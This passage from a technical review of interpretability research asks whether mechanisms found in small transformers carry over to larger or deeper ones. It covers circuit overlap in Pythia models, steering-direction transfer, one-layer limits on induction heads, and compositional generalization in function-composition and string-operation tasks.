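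This distinction is useful, but the evidence for the universal part is limited. According to Wilam, the share of specific neurons depends mostly on how ambiguous a keyword is, and "for" is equally ambiguous for every model that processes Python. The rankings may therefore agree because of a property of the language, even if the models recognize loops in different ways. He tested the neurons' causal role only in Qwen and only for Python. Of seven constructs, four clearly passed and two passed by a small margin. The seventh, "break", failed because removing random neurons had a larger effect than removing the supposedly specific ones. Two models are also too few to tell whether the differences come from the data, the architecture or the random seed, and Wilam plans to test a third.

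### When the method creates the difference

Comparing circuits across model sizes assumes that each model has one circuit for the task and that the method finds it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models read a random series of words, then the beginning of the same series again, and had to predict the next word. The researchers created five conditions by drawing the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, 75 in total, with a method that tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

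They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains.

| Pythia model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same band, but Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference in how models process rare and common words "phantom specialization". They took the connections found in all five conditions, added those found only for one band, and tested the resulting circuit on every band. If the added connections were specialized, they should mainly have improved performance on their own band, but the average improvement on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large. In the four larger models,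 the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

Finding no difference is convincing only if the method could have found one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to recall a memorized answer. In six of these models, they first confirmed that the rules used different groups of components, and their method then detected the difference. The method could still miss very small effects, or specialization within a component. The experiment mostly covers one task, with a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement.

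Bayat Makou and colleagues compared bands within each model but did not compare models of different sizes. Their results still matter for such a comparison, because separate extractions from the same model and band generally found fewer of the same connections in larger models. The overlap between two such circuits fell from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. At an overlap of 0.39, two circuits of equal size share only about 56% of their connections. Part of the decline is due to the number of possible connections. The model with a billion parameters has fewer heads than the one with 410 million and only an eighth as many possible connections, and its circuits overlap slightly more.

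The experiment also extends the causal evidence on induction heads to models with MLP layers and up to 1.4 billion parameters, at least for copying random words. Almost all of the known copying mechanism, in which previous-token heads supply information to induction heads, was among the connections found in all five conditions. This evidence is causal because the researchers found the connections by intervening on the models.

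The level of detail at which circuits are described is a further problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, once using whole attention heads and MLP layers as the units and once using individual MLP neurons. They then tested whether the same units recur across examples of a task, and whether removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

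Circuits made of whole components were consistent across a task's examples but not specific to the task. With the more favourable of two extraction methods, the components found in at least half of the examples made up a median of 89% of each example's circuit. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to the task but varied more between examples. The recurring neurons made up only 4% of each example's circuit, but removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29 points more than removing another task's.

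Whether a small and a large model look alike could therefore depend on whether someone compares whole components or neurons. Comparing whole components might make the models look alike only because both need the same general machinery for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks, from addition to science questions, shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Comparing neurons might make the models look different even if they use the same algorithm, since the neurons in a circuit already differ between two examples of the same task within a single model.

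The choice of extraction method can change the resulting circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani compared two methods that estimate a component's importance from gradients. For the same task in the same model, circuits from the two methods had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when both came from one of these methods, the one Tigges and colleagues used. On the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, that method recovered 2% to 15% of the accuracy of models above 160 million parameters, while their own method recovered 79% to 99% with circuits of the same size. The indirect-object result depends less on the extraction method, because Tigges and colleagues tested what the heads do as well as comparing lists of components. Their finding that circuits grow with the model depends on it more, since it is a count of the components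 the method selected.

### Transferring a direction from a small model to a large one

Bello and colleagues (2025) avoid comparing circuits in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. They test whether something found in a small model works when they insert it into a large one. Their hypothesis is that the activations of models trained on similar data are related by a linear map plus a constant. If h_S(x) and h_L(x) are the small and the large model's activations for the same text x, there should be a matrix A and a vector b such that

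h_L(x) ≈ A h_S(x) + b

for all texts. A and b can be estimated by running both models on many texts and minimizing the squared error.

The test uses steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Suppose that adding v makes the small model's answers more polite. The map turns h_S + v into

A(h_S + v) + b = (A h_S + b) + Av,

so the corresponding change in the large model is Av, and the constant b plays no role. The researcher adds Av to the large model's activations and checks whether its answers also become more polite. Bello and colleagues report that directions from small models often keep their effect in larger ones.

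This test involves intervening on the large model, not just comparing activations. If it succeeds, the large model both represents the property in the predicted direction and uses it. How surprising success is depends on where v comes from. Researchers often calculate a steering direction as the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of texts, such as polite and impolite ones. If the map fits both sets well, Av is automatically close to the same difference in the large model, which is the direction researchers would have found by working there directly. The test is more demanding if the map was fitted on unrelated text.

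The map also can't produce anything that the small model lacks. The residual stream has 768 dimensions in Pythia-160M and 2,048 in Pythia-1.4B, so changes transferred from the smaller model can reach at most 768 of the larger model's dimensions. A mechanism that exists only in the larger model could use the rest.

Two networks can share a direction without sharing an algorithm, as with Schiffman's directions for grammatical number. One could take the difference between the one-layer network's activations for F₁ and F₂, transfer it to the 12-layer network and see whether that network switches functions. If it did, the larger network would represent the choice of function in a form predictable from the smaller one, but the experiment wouldn't show whether it applies the function in one block or in six.

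### What would settle the question

The evidence so far is good for a few components and one complete algorithm in one family of models. The main missing evidence is a comparison that varies only size, includes several seeds at each size and tests what components do instead of where they are. Function composition suits this comparison because the networks take little compute to train. Researchers could widen the residual stream of Ramesh and colleagues' network from 120 numbers to 240 and 480, and train ten networks of each width on the same data. Keeping the network's 12 blocks would exclude the effect of depth.

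They would then apply the ablations and patches suggested earlier for the 12-layer network to all 30 networks. Each width provides 45 pairs of networks that differ only in their seed, and any two widths provide 100 pairs that also differ in size. If networks of different widths are at least as similar as networks of the same width, size has no detectable effect on the mechanism. If networks of the same width differ from each other, one small network is a poor guide even to others of its own size. If networks agree within each width but not between widths, the direct-study view is right about this task.

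Like Bayat Makou and colleagues, they would need a control showing that the method can detect a real difference. They could force a few networks to keep all functions in one MLP layer and others to spread them over several, then check that the comparison separates the two groups.

A smaller version of this test is already possible for language models. Pythia has nine training seeds at each of two sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters, which gives 72 pairs of equal size and 81 of different sizes. Models of both sizes are good at copying random words. However, the two sizes also differ in depth, and the range is narrow. Testing whether a mechanism survives growth by a factor of a hundred would require several training runs of much larger models.

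## Whether depth changes the algorithm

Widening a network gives it more room for computations it can already perform. Adding a layer also lets attention heads use the results of heads in earlier layers within a single forward pass. Whether a one-layer transformer can stand in for a deep one therefore depends on which algorithms need several layers and whether training finds those algorithms.

### From skip-trigrams to induction heads

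A one-layer attention-only model learns skip-trigrams, which are rules by which an earlier A makes C more likely after B. Elhage and colleagues could read these rules directly from the weights. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads did a lot of copying, making a word more likely to appear again where it would plausibly fit.

In a skip-trigram "A … B C", one set of weights determines how strongly B attends to A, and another determines which C the head promotes, regardless of B. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" therefore also wrongly promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

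With two layers, one head can influence where another attends, which makes induction heads possible, and these work for any token. Elhage and colleagues tested them on a series of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which tokens usually follow each other wouldn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. A one-layer model can imitate this only in special cases. For example, "Ralph" is a single token after a space but otherwise splits into "R" and "alph", and some one-layer heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph".

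The old algorithm remained alongside the new one. Most heads in the two-layer model took no significant part in composition and worked roughly like additional skip-trigram heads, so an explanation based on the one-layer model would still have been right about most of them.

The replacement can be more complete. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a two-layer model whose first-layer heads directly improved its predictions early in training, perhaps through skip-trigrams. At the end of training, removing these heads' direct effect on the output while leaving the second layer's activity unchanged lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. The model had apparently stopped relying on its early method, which a one-layer network could also use.

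### What one layer cannot do

These experiments leave open whether a one-layer transformer could learn the induction task with better training. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that it can't unless it is very large. The task is to output, for each token, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of precision solves the task for all inputs of length n, then the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and precision proportional to log n.

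The proof divides the input between two people. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number i and wants to know Alice's i-th bit. If Alice sends a single message without knowing i, the message must contain at least k bits. They now build a sequence in which Bob puts a marker before each of Alice's bits, with "?" before the i-th bit and 0 before the others, and adds another "?" at the end. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and i = 3, the sequence is

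0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

The token after the earlier "?" is 1, the bit Bob wants, so a transformer that solves the induction task gives him the answer. In a one-layer transformer, each head takes a weighted average over all positions. Alice can calculate her tokens' weighted average and total weight without knowing Bob's tokens, then send both for every head in a message of length proportional to hmp. Bob adds his own tokens' contribution to get the transformer's output. Since the message must contain at least k bits, and k is about half of n, hmp must grow with n.

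This argument fails for two layers. A first-layer head can copy each marker into the next position, so the second layer's input at Alice's positions depends on Bob's tokens. Alice can then no longer calculate her part alone.

The theorem places no limit on the functions that produce the queries, keys, values and final output, so a larger MLP layer doesn't help. But it applies to networks that are correct on every input, and it doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so we can infer little from it about a particular model on short texts. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) mentions a similar bound for recognizing correctly nested brackets. Earlier constructions used three layers for induction heads that match the last k tokens instead of just one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two are enough for any k, so the important difference for this family of tasks is between one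 layer and two.

Function composition in the step-by-step format avoids the bound. With five functions and six digits, the whole sequence has 41 tokens, and a head can find the next function's name by its position instead of by matching content.

### Composing functions in a single pass

In the direct format, the network has to compute each digit of the final result in one forward pass. Ramesh and colleagues tested this format with lookup tables and with permutations, which rearrange the six digits without changing them.

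| Functions to compose | Possible compositions | Compositions in training | Generalized to the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lookup tables | 3,125 | 2,000 | No |
| Two lookup tables | 625 | 500 | No |
| One permutation and one lookup table | 625 | 250 | Yes |

The researchers averaged accuracy over all compositions, including those in the training data. In the second experiment, a network that had memorized its 500 training compositions and guessed on the other 125 would still score 82%.

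Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the third combination worked because lookup tables change the digits' values and permutations change their places. A more specific reason is that the order of the two functions doesn't matter. Adding 3 to each digit of 274190 gives 507423, and reversing this gives 324705. Reversing first, then adding 3, gives the same string. A network can therefore use attention to fetch a digit from its old place and an MLP layer to look up its new value. It never has to feed the result of one lookup table into another, so the success is only weak evidence that the network can apply functions one after the other in a single pass.

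Even this required at least two or three layers. The position the network should read depends on the permutation's name, which is elsewhere in the input. A first layer can fetch the name, and a second can use it to decide where to read. Induction heads have the same kind of dependence. A single layer would have to fetch all six digits and use its MLP to choose among them. LSTMs trained on 250 compositions of the same type reached at most 69.1%.

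### One block per function

Ramesh and colleagues prove in Theorem C.2 that a three-block transformer can compose three arbitrary functions in a single pass. As in their one-layer design, attention finds a function's name by matching position codes. The codes now have three parts, one for each block. The first part matches the digit's position with that of F₁, the second with that of F₂ and the third with that of F₃. Each block copies one name and looks up the result in its own copy of the full table. The calculations are the same as in the step-by-step format, with blocks taking the place of forward passes.

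Every block needs the full table because any function could be applied at any step. With F only in block 1 and G only in block 2, the network could compute G(F(x)) but not F(G(x)). Ramesh and colleagues think the direct format is harder to learn because the network needs several copies of the table.

That may be true in general, but it can't explain the first two failures in the table. In both experiments, the compositions were in-order, so each function always acted at the same step. One copy of each function, with the groups arranged in the right order, would have been enough. Lack of space doesn't explain the failure on five functions either. Even five full copies of the lookup table need only 5 × 210 = 1,050 hidden units. The 12-layer network has 5,760, and more than twice as many blocks as steps.

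In Conjecture C.3, Ramesh and colleagues propose that a transformer needs O(L) layers to compose L functions directly, but only a fixed number in the step-by-step format. They assume that the transformer's width is at most polynomial in the number of functions. Without this limit, one layer would be enough, because it could store every composition separately.

If the conjecture means that depth must grow in proportion to L, it is probably too strong for this task. A network can combine lookup tables before it applies them to any digit. One block could combine F₁ with F₂ and F₃ with F₄ at the same time, and the next could combine the two resulting tables into one. Since each block halves the number of remaining tables, 64 functions would need six blocks to combine the tables and one to apply the result, instead of 64 blocks. Combining two tables of ten digits takes about 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000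 hidden units, no matter how many functions there are. Sanford and colleagues mention a related result, that the number of layers needed for a chain of k induction steps must grow at least in proportion to log k if a standard conjecture about parallel computation is true.

A deep transformer could therefore compose functions in a single pass either by applying them one after another or by first merging their tables, while a one-layer transformer of moderate width could do neither.

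### Why more training data did not help

One possible explanation for the failures is that the network did not see each function often enough. Ramesh and colleagues estimate the necessary amount of data with the coupon collector's problem. If each composition shows one of 21 functions at random, the expected number of compositions until every function has appeared is

21 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/21) ≈ 77.

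If each composition shows five functions, the number of compositions needed falls to about 77/5 ≈ 15. In the simplified model, this lower figure applies to the step-by-step format, where the network can learn a function from any step. In the direct format, the network has to learn each function separately for every step. Each block then learns only one function from each composition, so the network needs about five times as many compositions.

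Both numbers are far smaller than the 2,000 compositions on which direct training failed, so coverage alone can't explain the failure. The gap is even larger for in-order compositions, in which a function occurs only at its home position and the network has to learn it only once in either format. A random sample of these needs about 18 compositions on average to include every choice at every position.

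A better explanation is that the direct format gives the network too little information about the intermediate results. The training data contain G(F(x)) but rarely F(x) alone, since fewer than 1% of the in-order compositions consist of a single function. The network can also represent an intermediate digit by any symbol, as long as later blocks decode it correctly, so there are 10! equally good codes for each intermediate step. It has to use the same code in all compositions to generalize, but it can fit the training data by memorizing each composition separately.

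Ramesh and colleagues also blame optimization. They compare recovering the individual functions from their compositions to finding the smallest set of elements that generates a group, which is a hard problem in group theory. They suspect that gradient descent (the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error) ends up with weights that memorize, but they did not test this explanation directly. The problem doesn't arise in the step-by-step format because training corrects every intermediate result.

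Because the direct format failed, it is more plausible that the one-layer and 12-layer networks work alike in the step-by-step format. If a 12-layer transformer doesn't learn to apply two lookup tables in one pass when the task requires it, it is unlikely to do so when the task doesn't. It probably applies one function per pass, as the one-layer network must, although it may use several blocks to do so. Greater depth also didn't clearly improve accuracy, since one layer was enough for in-order compositions and the deepest networks did worse.

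### Theories tested on trained networks

The gap between what a transformer can compute and what it learns also appears in tasks other than lookup tables. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do in a single forward pass with the performance of trained networks. They classified 19 tasks as easy or hard under each theory that applied. They trained four-layer transformers on each task, with five random seeds and inputs of up to 256 items. A task counted as easy in practice if at least one network came 90% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy at the largest input size.

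Predictions that a task would be hard were right in 34 of 40 cases, while predictions that a task would be easy were right in only 47 of 83. The cases are not independent, since 12 of the 34 correct predictions concern two graph tasks that every applicable theory classified as hard. But the difference fits Altabaa and colleagues' explanation. Predictions that a task will be easy often rest on hand-built networks, and training may not find the same weights. Others are made only because a theory does not rule the task out.

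A theory can correctly predict that a task will be hard but give the wrong reason. Several theories imply that transformers can't determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The trained networks did fail at this, but they were barely better than chance even on their own training examples, which were only eight bits long. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle was optimization rather than a limit on what transformers can express.

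The task most similar to function composition is a chain of induction steps. In the two-step version, the network finds a token and then repeats the search using that token. The four-layer networks learned one step at every input size but two steps only for inputs of eight items. They did not learn three steps at any size. Five of the six applicable theories classified all three versions as easy. As in the direct format of Ramesh and colleagues, the networks learned a single operation but mostly failed to learn a chain of them.

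In another task, the small transformers had to determine whether a graph contains a particular edge. They failed when trained only on the final answer, but could learn the task when training gave them intermediate answers, one for every edge. Step-by-step training helps in a similar way.

Altabaa and colleagues also tested five pretrained language models, having switched off reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. On long inputs, these models failed to find the majority value in a list or look up an item by its index, though the small transformers had learned both tasks. The pretrained models could, however, determine whether a graph contained an edge. These results depend on training data and training methods as well as architecture, so they can't isolate the effect of depth. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks for inputs of up to 128 items.

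These results suggest caution about Theorem C.1, which also rests on a hand-built network. The theorem can support a prediction that a task will be easy, but not a prediction about which mechanism a trained network will use. The 12-layer network's out-of-order failures have already shown that training can find a narrower solution. The seven theories exclude models that write out intermediate steps, so the scores above don't apply directly to Theorem C.1. But each step is still a single forward pass, and training may find different weights for it than the theorem specifies. The lower bound of Sanford and colleagues is more secure because it holds for any training method.

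### Experiments that vary only depth

For the step-by-step format, the most useful experiment would be to train networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 blocks on the same data, with the same width and ten seeds each. The comparison should include only networks with nearly perfect accuracy on unseen in-order compositions, since very deep networks may differ only because they trained badly. Researchers would then patch the output of one MLP layer at a time between runs with different functions, as suggested earlier for attention layers. If patching a single layer switched the answer at every depth, the one-layer explanation would hold for the deeper networks. If the deeper networks switched answers only when several layers' outputs were patched together, depth would have changed how they apply a function.

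The direct format needs a different test, since the networks didn't learn to compose lookup tables at all. Researchers could adapt the weights from Theorem C.2 to a standard transformer and continue training it on the 2,000 compositions. If it remained accurate on the other 1,125, the difficulty would be in finding the solution. If it gradually lost that accuracy, training would push the network towards memorization even when it started with a working solution.

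If another training method produced a network that composes lookup tables in one pass, a further intervention could identify its algorithm. The activations at the position of F₄ would contain information about F₃ only if the network merges tables before applying them. In that case, replacing these activations with those from a run with a different F₃ would change the answer. The replacement would have no effect in a network built like the one in Theorem C.2.

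## Whether other small transformers compose in the same way

According to Ramesh and colleagues, attention layers select a function and MLP layers apply it. If the universality hypothesis holds for composition, small transformers trained on other compositional tasks should divide these steps between attention and MLP layers in a similar way. Other researchers have since studied tasks very different from lookup tables on digits, including inferring a rule from an example, adding the values of variables, and translating sentences.

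### Rules defined in the prompt

The lookup tables never change, so a network can store them in its weights. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, used functions that change from one prompt to the next. A prompt contains a question, the colours that some letters stand for, and an example of each function:

- Question: B S A
- Colours: A = red, B = blue, C = green, D = pink
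- Example: C S D = pink green

Here S swaps its two arguments, so the answer is "red blue". Other functions repeat or rearrange their arguments to produce up to five colours. The network has to infer the rule from the example, because S may stand for a different function in the next prompt.

The network has an encoder, which reads the whole prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Each has two layers with eight attention heads. After training on 10,000 prompts, the network correctly answered 98% of 2,000 test prompts that contained new combinations of colours and functions.

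Tang and colleagues traced the answer back through the attention heads and found that the network matches places in the example to places in the question. It produces "red" in five steps:

1. One head copies A's place in the question, which is third, to the A in "A = red".
2. Another head passes "third" on to "red".
3. In the example, two heads supply "pink" with the positions of D and S, which together indicate that D is third in "C S D".
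4. A decoder head reads "pink", the first colour after the equals sign, and picks up "third".
5. The output head finds the colour that step 2 labelled "third" and copies it to the answer.

The last two steps then repeat for "green", which leads to first place, B and "blue".

Ablations supported this account. For example, removing the head from step 1 and a similar head erased the information about places further along the route. The researchers also swapped the place information of A and B, and the output head's attention moved from red to blue. This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because general damage would be unlikely to redirect attention to the predicted colour. However, the researchers did not show a complete change in the answer, which would have required editing several heads with similar functions together.

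In this network, attention both selects and applies the function. The researchers assign no step to an MLP layer, though an MLP might compare the two positions in step 3. The mechanism differs from the one for function composition because an MLP can't store a table for a function defined only in the prompt, and only attention can rearrange symbols. The questions also apply one function to new arguments instead of chaining several, so the network never has to use its own result as the next input.

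### One adder for numbers and variables

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a transformer to add two numbers modulo 59, either of which may be replaced by a variable. For example, given c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, the network must compute b + 19, which is 36. The network has two layers with one attention head each. Only the second layer has an MLP, because the researchers found the task didn't require one in the first.

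The training data left out about 30% of the 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers. In training, some variables never appeared first in a sum, and some never appeared second. The network was 99.4% accurate on held-out pairs and 99.6% accurate on variables in positions where they hadn't appeared in training.

The first layer copies each variable's name to the position of its assigned number, and copies the two terms of the sum to the position of the equals sign. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers whose variable names match those terms and copies them, much as an induction head would. The MLP then adds the two numbers using waves, like the modular addition networks described earlier. The MLP receives almost the same vector for "b + 19" with b = 17 as for "17 + 19".

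To test the adder separately, Exoo and colleagues fed all 3,481 pairs directly into the last part of the network. It got all but two right (99.94%), which shows that this part is sufficient for addition. They don't report patching activity from one sum into another, which would test whether the whole network relies on this vector alone.

The MLP does the addition for both kinds of input, which is unsurprising because the network has only one MLP. The two kinds of input also arrive in the same form, which is more informative because the MLP could have used separate hidden units for each.

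The test on held-out pairs is also easier than it seems. When the researchers removed 1 + 3, they removed it in every form that uses variables, but they don't mention removing 3 + 1. If they held out ordered pairs at random, about 70% of the held-out sums appeared in the training data in reverse order. Attention adds the two numbers' vectors, so both orders give the MLP nearly the same input. The network must still have been at least 98% accurate on the other held-out sums to reach 99.4% overall, so it did learn to add.

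Training had three phases. In the first 5,000 steps, the network learned to add plain numbers. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, attention began to match variables, and accuracy on sums with variables rose sharply. The network still failed when the variable b was in an unfamiliar place, until it corrected this between steps 14,500 and 16,000. A second run had similar jumps at different times, but its late errors involved the variable k. The detailed analysis of the mechanism covers only one run.

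There is also a theoretical explanation for why the network reuses its adder. In a simplified model that can already add, the first training step on sums with one variable mainly strengthens attention between matching variable names. If attention fetches the right number, the existing adder produces the right answer, so training doesn't need to build a second one.

Here attention selects the numbers to add, whereas in function composition it selects the function. In both cases, the network stores a calculation once and uses it wherever the inputs come from. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports related evidence from a transformer trained on ten string-editing operations. Similar operations had overlapping circuits that partly worked for each other's tasks, and circuits could be combined to represent more complex operations. This overlap is more like the distributed storage that Ramesh and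 colleagues suspect in their 12-layer network than the single table in their one-layer network.

### A network that generalizes only partly by rules

Good performance on new combinations doesn't show that a network composes them by rules. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, tested this on language. They trained a transformer with three encoder and three decoder layers on 80,000 artificial English sentences. One version translated the sentences into Japanese, and another converted them into logical formulas (semantic parsing).

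In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table." At test time, they modified indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). The network was over 99% accurate on familiar structures but did much worse on these sentences.

The researchers then looked for a subnetwork that generalized better. They trained a mask that switched off some weights and left the rest unchanged. The subnetworks kept roughly 50% to 70% of the weights in each layer.

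| Task | New position of the phrase | Whole network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Semantic parsing | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Semantic parsing | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

The researchers trained the masks on sentences with the new structures and tested them on other sentences of the same type. This training may therefore have built part of the solution instead of only finding it, although they cite evidence that such masks learn little themselves.

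To find out what the subnetworks used, Kumon and Yanaka removed grammatical information from the activations at every layer, so that no linear classifier could recover it. Accuracy on indirect objects fell almost to zero when they removed all information about how words group into phrases, but it fell much less when they removed only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects. A subnetwork that applied the grammatical rule should have failed completely in both cases, so they conclude that the subnetwork partly relies on a non-compositional solution. In the translation network, this solution was in place by about epoch 200 of 500, while the use of grammar continued to develop.

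The conclusion depends on the removal being complete. The researchers removed information about phrases and information about dependencies between words in separate experiments, but both indicate which noun a phrase modifies, so a network that lost one might still use the other. Their checks show that each removal worked, but not that the network had no substitute.

On the subject sentences, however, removing information about phrases that modify subjects reduced accuracy almost as much as removing all phrase information, so the subnetwork seems to have used the rule when it succeeded. One network can therefore use a rule for one kind of new combination and something else for another.

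The study doesn't separate the roles of attention and MLP layers, so it can't confirm or refute the select-and-apply scheme. But its method could help explain why the 12-layer network of Ramesh and colleagues failed on out-of-order compositions. If a mask trained on some of these compositions made the network succeed on others, the network would contain a more general mechanism that its other parts override.

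### Sequences that are new only in form

A network can also appear to compose functions because it can pass the test without composing them. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues identify two properties of the training and test data that strongly affect measured generalization.

Composition equivalence means that different sequences of functions give the same output for every input. For example, "mode" returns the most frequent letter in a string. Sorting the string first makes no difference, and neither does sorting the single letter afterwards, so "sort, then mode" and "mode, then sort" are equivalent. A network that has learned one of them can get the other right without composing anything new.

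Module coverage is the extent to which each function appears in the same positions and next to the same functions in training as in testing. It is poor if a function comes first in many test sequences but never in training, or if function F is followed by function G in the test data but not in the training data.

Pruthi and colleagues trained three-layer transformers with six heads per layer on two sets of six functions. One set consists of random lookup tables on the alphabet, like those of Ramesh and colleagues. The other consists of string operations: sort, mode, shift each letter, keep only vowels, concatenate two strings, and list the different letters in two strings. They combined the functions into sequences of two to six, using 80% of the sequences for training and 20% for testing. An answer counts as correct only if the whole string is right.

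| Functions | Identity function added? | Direct format | Step-by-step format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | No | 0% | Nearly perfect |
| Lookup tables | Yes | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| String operations | No | Partly successful, especially with 4 to 6 functions | Nearly perfect |
| String operations | Yes | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |

The 0% is striking because the networks trained on 24 of the 30 sequences possible with two lookup tables and still got none of the other six right. Networks with 12 layers and 12 heads showed similar trends for both sets of functions without the identity, so a lack of depth doesn't explain the failure.

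Adding the identity function makes the test much easier. Six functions and one identity can be arranged in 7! = 5,040 ways, but the position of the identity doesn't affect the result, so there are only 720 different functions, with seven sequences for each. In a random split, an average of 4.8 of the six equivalents of a test sequence are in the training data, and the probability that none are is 0.2⁶, or about 0.006%. A network could therefore memorize 720 functions and learn to ignore the identity. In the experiments, networks needed about four or five equivalents in training to generalize to the others.

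To test this more directly, they varied the share of test sequences with an equivalent in the training data. For sequences of all six string operations, accuracy in the direct format rose from 0.4% when no test sequences had an equivalent to 10% when half did and 78% when all did.

These figures use a loose definition of equivalence. The researchers linked two sequences if their outputs matched on at least 1% of strings, and put sequences in the same class if a chain of such links connected them. When they required a match on 95% of strings, accuracy was 84% on the split that was meant to have no shared equivalents. They attribute this to weaker equivalences that the stricter definition missed. But separating the looser classes may also change module coverage, since the classes they show differ mainly in their last functions. The result for lookup tables is easier to interpret because it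 comes from random splits with no known equivalents.

### When functions appear in new places

To measure module coverage, Pruthi and colleagues compare how often each function f occurs at each position j of a sequence of length k:

D = (1/k) Σⱼ Σ_f P_test,j(f) log [P_test,j(f) / P_train,j(f)].

D is 0 if the frequencies are the same. Suppose F occupies a position in 90% of training sequences and G in 10%, and the test sequences reverse these shares. This position then contributes 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.76, to D. If a function occurs at a position in testing but never in training, D is infinite, as it is for the out-of-order compositions of Ramesh and colleagues.

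Accuracy fell steadily as D increased, in both formats and for both sets of functions. A similar measure for neighbouring pairs mattered for the string operations, but for lookup tables it mattered only when some pairs were missing from the training data. Testing on sequences of a different length from those in training also reduced accuracy in the step-by-step format, partly because the functions then appear in different positions.

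Step-by-step networks with absolute position codes were more sensitive to functions in new places than those with relative codes, especially on lookup tables. An absolute code enters the residual stream, where the MLP layers can also use it, while a relative code affects only the attention scores. This result fits the possibility that the MLP layers of the 12-layer network apply a function correctly only at its usual step, but the evidence isn't conclusive because attention also uses the position code to find the function's name.

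Even when a network writes out its intermediate steps, they may not show how it reaches its answer. On string operations, networks that worked step by step sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate steps, so they must have taken a shortcut. On lookup tables, however, the final answers were right exactly as often as the full sequences of steps were.

### Equivalence in larger models

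Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3-1B, a pretrained model from Google, on the string operations. Its accuracy depended on shared equivalents in the same way as the small networks' accuracy, and it was low when the training and test data shared none.

They then tested Meta's Llama 3-8B on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, where the model has to predict a program's output. The benchmark contains several programs that solve the same problem in different ways. They chose nine problems with six programs each and fine-tuned the model on data that included four of the six programs for either none, five or all nine of the problems. Accuracy improved substantially when the training data included equivalent programs, but only slightly when it didn't. The improvement remained when they replaced the function names with random strings, so the model hadn't just learned to associate a name with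 an answer.

This is weaker evidence than the experiments on artificial functions. Equivalent programs also give the model practice with relevant code, and some used quite different libraries. Performance on a few problems improved without any equivalent programs, so the researchers don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement.

### What this changes about earlier results

The main result of Ramesh and colleagues still holds. Their step-by-step networks generalized from few compositions of lookup tables, and the new networks do so without any equivalents of the test compositions in the training data. In the experiment where all five positions shared the same four functions, the identity function did make some sequences equivalent, so the 3,125 sequences amount to at most 1,365 different functions. But 50 training compositions can cover at most 50 of these, so equivalence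 can't explain the 100% accuracy.

Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the earlier networks scored above zero in the direct format because the averages included training compositions and because the identity function made some compositions equivalent. The first reason is sound, but the second doesn't apply to in-order compositions, which have no equivalents of this type because moving the identity would move another function out of its position.

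Pruthi and colleagues also conclude that direct networks fail on sequences that produce new functions from input to output. That conclusion is probably too broad. The earlier direct networks generalized to unseen pairs of one permutation and one lookup table, and if each pair has a fixed order, every pair is a different function. The network in *Assign and Add* also combines variable lookup with addition in a single pass. In both cases, attention can do one part of the task and an MLP the other.

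Researchers who want to explain compositional generalization should therefore remove equivalences before they look for a mechanism. Otherwise, they might search a network that is nearly perfect on padded lookup tables for the place where it combines six functions, when it has only memorized the results.

### Simplified models that diverge on new inputs

The same risk applies to explanations. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets. In "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")". The first layer seemed to calculate how deeply the brackets were nested, and the second seemed to use this depth to find the matching bracket.

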